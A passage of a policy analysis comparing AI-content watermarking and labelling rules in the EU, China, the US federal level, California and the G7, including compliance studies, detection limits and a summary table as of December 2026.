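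In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) names Apple and OpenAI among the companies working with Google to spread its SynthID watermarks. Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, supports transparency but warns that more regulation could harm competitiveness while the technology is still developing. She also fears that overlapping labels and legal notices will confuse people, much as Madiega feared that people would ignore them.

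### Compliance and the dispute over Anthropic's watermark

In a 2025 study, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig compared the practices of 50 widely used image generators with the AI Act and found adequate watermarking in 38% and adequate deepfake labelling in 18%. Article 50 did not yet apply, so the shortfalls were not breaches of the law. The watermarking figure may be slightly too low, because outsiders can easily miss a watermark if the company does not share its detector.

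Text is even harder to check. In August 2026, users objected to Anthropic's text watermark, and the company replied. Nemecek and colleagues argue that outsiders could not verify either side's claims. A user who suspects that a watermark has made an answer worse cannot see what the model would have written without it. The company can compare the two versions, but it has an interest in the result. Nemecek and colleagues tested open models, so their results may not apply to Anthropic's models.

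The Code would do little to settle such a dispute. None of the four criteria covers whether a watermark harms output quality. Providers test their own systems, and authorities can ask for the documentation, but the Code does not require providers to publish the results. If a company restricts its text detector to experts, its users cannot check whether the watermark is there. Independent researchers could test detection with the access that the Code guarantees them, but to measure quality they would also need the same model without the watermark.

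### Is the requirement worth having?

The EU did not adopt Lisinska and Castro's proposal to limit the marking duty to media with provably secure and robust watermarks. However, the Code partly allows for weak technology by exempting short texts and letting providers restrict unreliable detectors. Taken literally, the proposal would probably exempt every kind of content, because Zhang and colleagues' proof about removing watermarks is not limited to text.

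A mark that falls short of that standard can still be useful, because many people who share AI-generated pictures have no reason to remove it. The European Commission expects large platforms to use marks to find and label AI-generated content. This could work well for images, video and sound, where watermarks and metadata can compensate for each other's weaknesses. However, the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the marks. If a platform strips the metadata from an uploaded picture, only the watermark is left.

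The objection is stronger for text. Detection works poorly at the lengths people often write, a second AI system can remove the mark, and the public may have no access to the detector. Lisinska and Castro's concern that ineffective marks will confuse people also applies, because readers may assume that a human wrote any text without a detectable mark. For now, a text watermark is more useful to a researcher looking for patterns across thousands of long documents than to a teacher checking one essay.

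## What the United States, China and the G7 did

China's rules were the only measures Madiega cites from outside the EU that legally required companies to mark AI content when the briefing appeared in December 2023. The American measures were promises by companies and instructions to government agencies, and the G7 had adopted a voluntary code.

### China's rules of 2023

According to the briefing's summary on the European Parliament's website, China had "taken steps to ban AI-generated images without watermarks". The rules in force at the time were the central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using software to generate or edit text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes.

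Under the provisions, companies that offer such services must mark everything their users produce or edit, in a way that does not interfere with use, and must keep logs. If the output could confuse or mislead the public, the company must also add a conspicuous label. This applies to services such as chatbots, imitated voices, swapped faces and realistic virtual scenes. Other services only have to offer a labelling function and tell users about it.

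"Ban" describes these rules only loosely. The English translation uses the words "symbols" and "labels" rather than "watermarks", and the duties cover text and sound as well as images. The rules do not prohibit unmarked images as such. The closest provision forbids using technical means to delete, alter or conceal the marks. Someone who made a picture with software on their own computer and posted it unmarked would not clearly have broken that provision, because there was no mark to remove.

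The provisions set no fines of their own. Authorities punish violations under other laws, with heavier penalties when the consequences are serious. They can also order a provider to stop registering users if they find a major security risk.

In China, marking was also part of a wider system of control. Providers must verify users' real identities, review users' inputs and the system's outputs, and report illegal or "negative" information to the authorities. Officials could use the logs and identity checks to find the person who requested a piece of content, which is not the aim of Article 50. The briefing's summary does not mention this difference.

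### China's labelling measures of 2025

The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) made these duties much more specific from 1 September 2025. A mandatory national standard on labelling methods took effect the same day.

The measures require visible or audible labels for the potentially misleading services listed in 2023. Text needs a notice at the beginning, middle or end, or beside it on the screen. Audio needs a spoken notice or a recognisable rhythm, and video needs a notice on its opening screen or around the player. If users can download the content, the file must contain the label.

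Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the content as synthetic and gives the provider's name or code and a reference number. Almost two years after the briefing described China as moving to ban images without watermarks, the government still only encouraged providers to add them. The EU's Code of Practice has stronger watermarking provisions for its signatories.

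Platforms that distribute content have to check what people upload and label it according to the evidence:

- If the metadata contains a hidden label, the platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- If there is no such label but the uploader says that AI made the content, the platform says that it may be AI-generated.
- If neither applies but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it says that the content is suspected of being AI-generated.

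The platform then adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata. This lets viewers benefit from hidden labels without running a detector themselves. But looking for "other traces" amounts to after-the-fact detection, which the EU's Code does not make compulsory because its drafters considered it too immature. A platform could label a photographer's genuine picture as suspected AI content. The word "suspected" shows viewers that the platform is unsure, but the measures set out no procedure for challenging the label.

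Users who publish AI-generated content on a platform must declare it. A provider may give users output without a visible label if they ask for it and the service agreement sets out their responsibilities. The provider must then keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

The measures also prohibit people from "maliciously" deleting, altering, forging or concealing labels, or supplying tools for doing so. The 2023 rule did not require malice, so, read literally, it could have covered a researcher who removed a label to test its robustness.

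### Washington's promises and instructions

The United States began with voluntary commitments that seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, made to the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to develop ways, such as watermarks or records of origin, for people to tell when sound or images were AI-generated. The promise did not cover text, and there was no penalty for breaking it.

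President Biden followed with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. According to Fábrega and colleagues, the order defined watermarking as embedding information in AI output, "typically difficult to remove", to verify the output's authenticity, origin or later changes. The definition covered text as well as photos, video and audio. Many text watermarks would not meet it because they are too easy to remove.

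The order required agencies to report on standards, tools and methods for authenticating, labelling and detecting AI content. It did not oblige AI companies to mark anything. The briefing's summary therefore accurately describes the US administration as "tasked with" developing labelling mechanisms.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, responded with *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4) in 2024. Of the six policy papers that Fábrega and colleagues studied, it was the only one with recommendations on how to put the techniques into practice, and it covered their limitations in the most detail. NIST described five ways of making hidden watermarks. One is to change pixels or tokens in a predictable pattern, but NIST warned that compression, cropping or a simple find-and-replace could remove this kind of mark.

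NIST also noted that malicious users often choose freely available models, whose safeguards they can easily remove. It found little agreement on how to design effective labels. Its technical conclusions were close to Madiega's, but they were non-binding guidance.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Fábrega and colleagues list the NIST report, which was meant to support the order's policy, as still in place and say that a later executive order on AI contains no watermarking requirements.

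### What American lawmakers proposed

Meanwhile, Congress and the states produced many bills. Fábrega and colleagues searched public trackers and official databases for documents published between January 2022 and early January 2025. Two researchers classified what each document covered, whom it bound and what it required. Of the 43 legislative documents, 32 came from 18 states, ten were federal bills and one was the AI Act. The counts cover only what the trackers contained, so they may omit some American bills.

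Seven of the 43 bills became law, including the AI Act. None of the federal bills passed. Most of the other 36 lapsed at the end of a legislative session, and lawmakers can introduce them again. Louisiana's governor vetoed one bill, citing concerns about free speech.

Twenty-six documents required people who use AI tools to disclose that they used them, usually in a particular setting. The most common setting by far was elections and political advertising, which appeared in 17 bills. Only 14 documents required the providers of AI models to mark their output. Of the six American laws that passed, only California's AI Transparency Act required this. Four others required users to disclose their use of AI, and Florida's called for the development of standards.

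Duties on users are hard to enforce because the authorities have to watch a very large number of people, and the rules may also restrict anonymous speech. Duties on providers avoid much of this, but Fábrega and colleagues found that every bill imposing them set requirements for all of a model's output. Read literally, such requirements can be impossible to meet, because a one-word answer is too short to hold a watermark.

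Only two of the 14 documents with duties on providers, both Californian, mentioned a process for detecting hidden marks. Under the others, a company could in principle comply by using a mark that nobody could detect. This criticism is fair for most of the American bills but a little harsh on the AI Act, which requires output to be detectable but leaves the method to providers and the Code. Only ten of the 43 documents mentioned robustness, and these gave little indication of which changes a mark had to survive.

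Some bills set specific requirements that were less helpful. One in Pennsylvania would have required a mark covering 30% of an image or video at an opacity of at least 50%. Viewers would easily see such a mark, but it would ruin most pictures.

### California's AI Transparency Act

In 2024, California passed the most important American law on marking AI-generated content, the *California AI Transparency Act*, and has since amended it twice. The original act applied to generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. It required providers to offer a free detection tool, give users the option of a visible label, and include a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. It did not require marks in text.

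The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the start of California's AI labeling law from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the same date as Article 50. Gonzalez (2026) wrote in *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* that detection tools were missing about two weeks after the law took effect.

On 30 September 2026, California changed the law again through SB 1000 (CalMatters, 2026). The amendment removed the user threshold, so a small developer whose system is publicly accessible in California now has the same basic duties as OpenAI. An exemption that covered certain games, television and films now covers only video games (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). Systems designed mainly to help people with disabilities are exempt until 2029.

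The hidden disclosure must include a unique identifier and specify the provider, the system and its version, the time and date, and whether the system created or altered the content. Fábrega and colleagues warn that such requirements can exceed what a watermark can carry and may expose sensitive information about when someone made something. California's act reduces the capacity problem by allowing the disclosure to link to a permanent web page, so a watermark could carry a short code while the page holds the rest. The act also excludes text, the hardest medium to watermark.

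The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", but only as far as this is technically feasible. No known watermark is permanent, so courts will probably have to decide how much that exception allows.

SB 1000 also removed the duty to offer a visible label. In its findings, the legislature said conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. But without a visible label, people depend on a detection tool or the website where they see the picture. To address this, the act requires platforms with more than two million monthly users to look for standard records of origin and show the results from January 2027. They may not knowingly remove those records if keeping them is technically feasible. The European Commission only encourages platforms to do this.

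Two other duties address problems that marking AI output cannot solve by itself. From January 2027, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly host a generative system that does not add the required disclosures. This addresses Madiega's question about open-source software more directly than the EU's rules do, although people can still disable the marking after downloading the model. Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale from January 2028 must, where feasible, add a hidden record of origin by default. A newspaper could then look for evidence that a photograph is genuine, instead of relying on the absence of an AI mark.

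Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day counts as a separate violation. The state attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels can sue.

The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) also announces a new ban on deleting digital watermarks. Seven of the documents that Fábrega and colleagues studied contained similar bans. The researchers warn that such bans could make ordinary image compression an offence and discourage the testing that improves watermarks. Only one of the seven bans, in an Ohio bill, was limited to people who meant to conceal that AI had made the content.

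### The federal position in late 2026

As of December 2026, no US federal law imposes a general duty to mark AI content. The White House favours voluntary action. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that leading AI executives met President Trump in late September and endorsed self-regulation, while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign. According to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), states were increasingly regulating AI six months after Trump warned them not to.

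Congress could still block these state laws. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a House draft from June that would override state AI laws for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft from September that would also override them and give AI companies a duty of care. Whether either would affect California's marking rules depends on the final wording. If Congress overrode those rules without adding a federal marking duty, American users would have to rely on the companies' promises and any marks they add for other markets.

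### The G7 code

The G7 adopted its International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima Process. In it, the G7 asks companies to develop and use reliable ways of authenticating content and tracing its origin, "such as watermarking", so that users can identify AI-generated content. The briefing's summary is accurate in saying that the G7 "asked" companies to act.

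The G7 code is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It does not require a particular technique or error rate. Since 2025, companies have been able to publish reports through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) on how they apply the code. Outsiders can compare these reports but cannot use them to test a watermark. The code's main contribution is an aim that governments with very different laws could accept.

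### The five approaches compared

The table shows the position in December 2026, including duties in California that begin in 2027.

| | Who must mark | Media | Visible or hidden | Detection duty | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers; deployers must label deepfakes and some public-interest text | Text, images, audio, video | Machine-readable marks from providers; visible or audible labels from deployers | Providers must make output detectable | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
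| China | Service providers; platforms and people who publish AI content also have labelling duties | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Both; hidden labels go in metadata, and watermarks are optional | Platforms must check uploads | Penalties under other laws |
| US federal level | Nobody, under any general law | None required | Neither required | None | None |
| California | Providers of generative systems publicly accessible in the state | Images, audio, video | Hidden | Providers must offer a free tool; large platforms must check for records of origin from 2027 | $5,000 per violation per day |
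| G7 | Developers of advanced AI, voluntarily | AI-generated content in general | Not specified; watermarking is an example | No binding duty | None |
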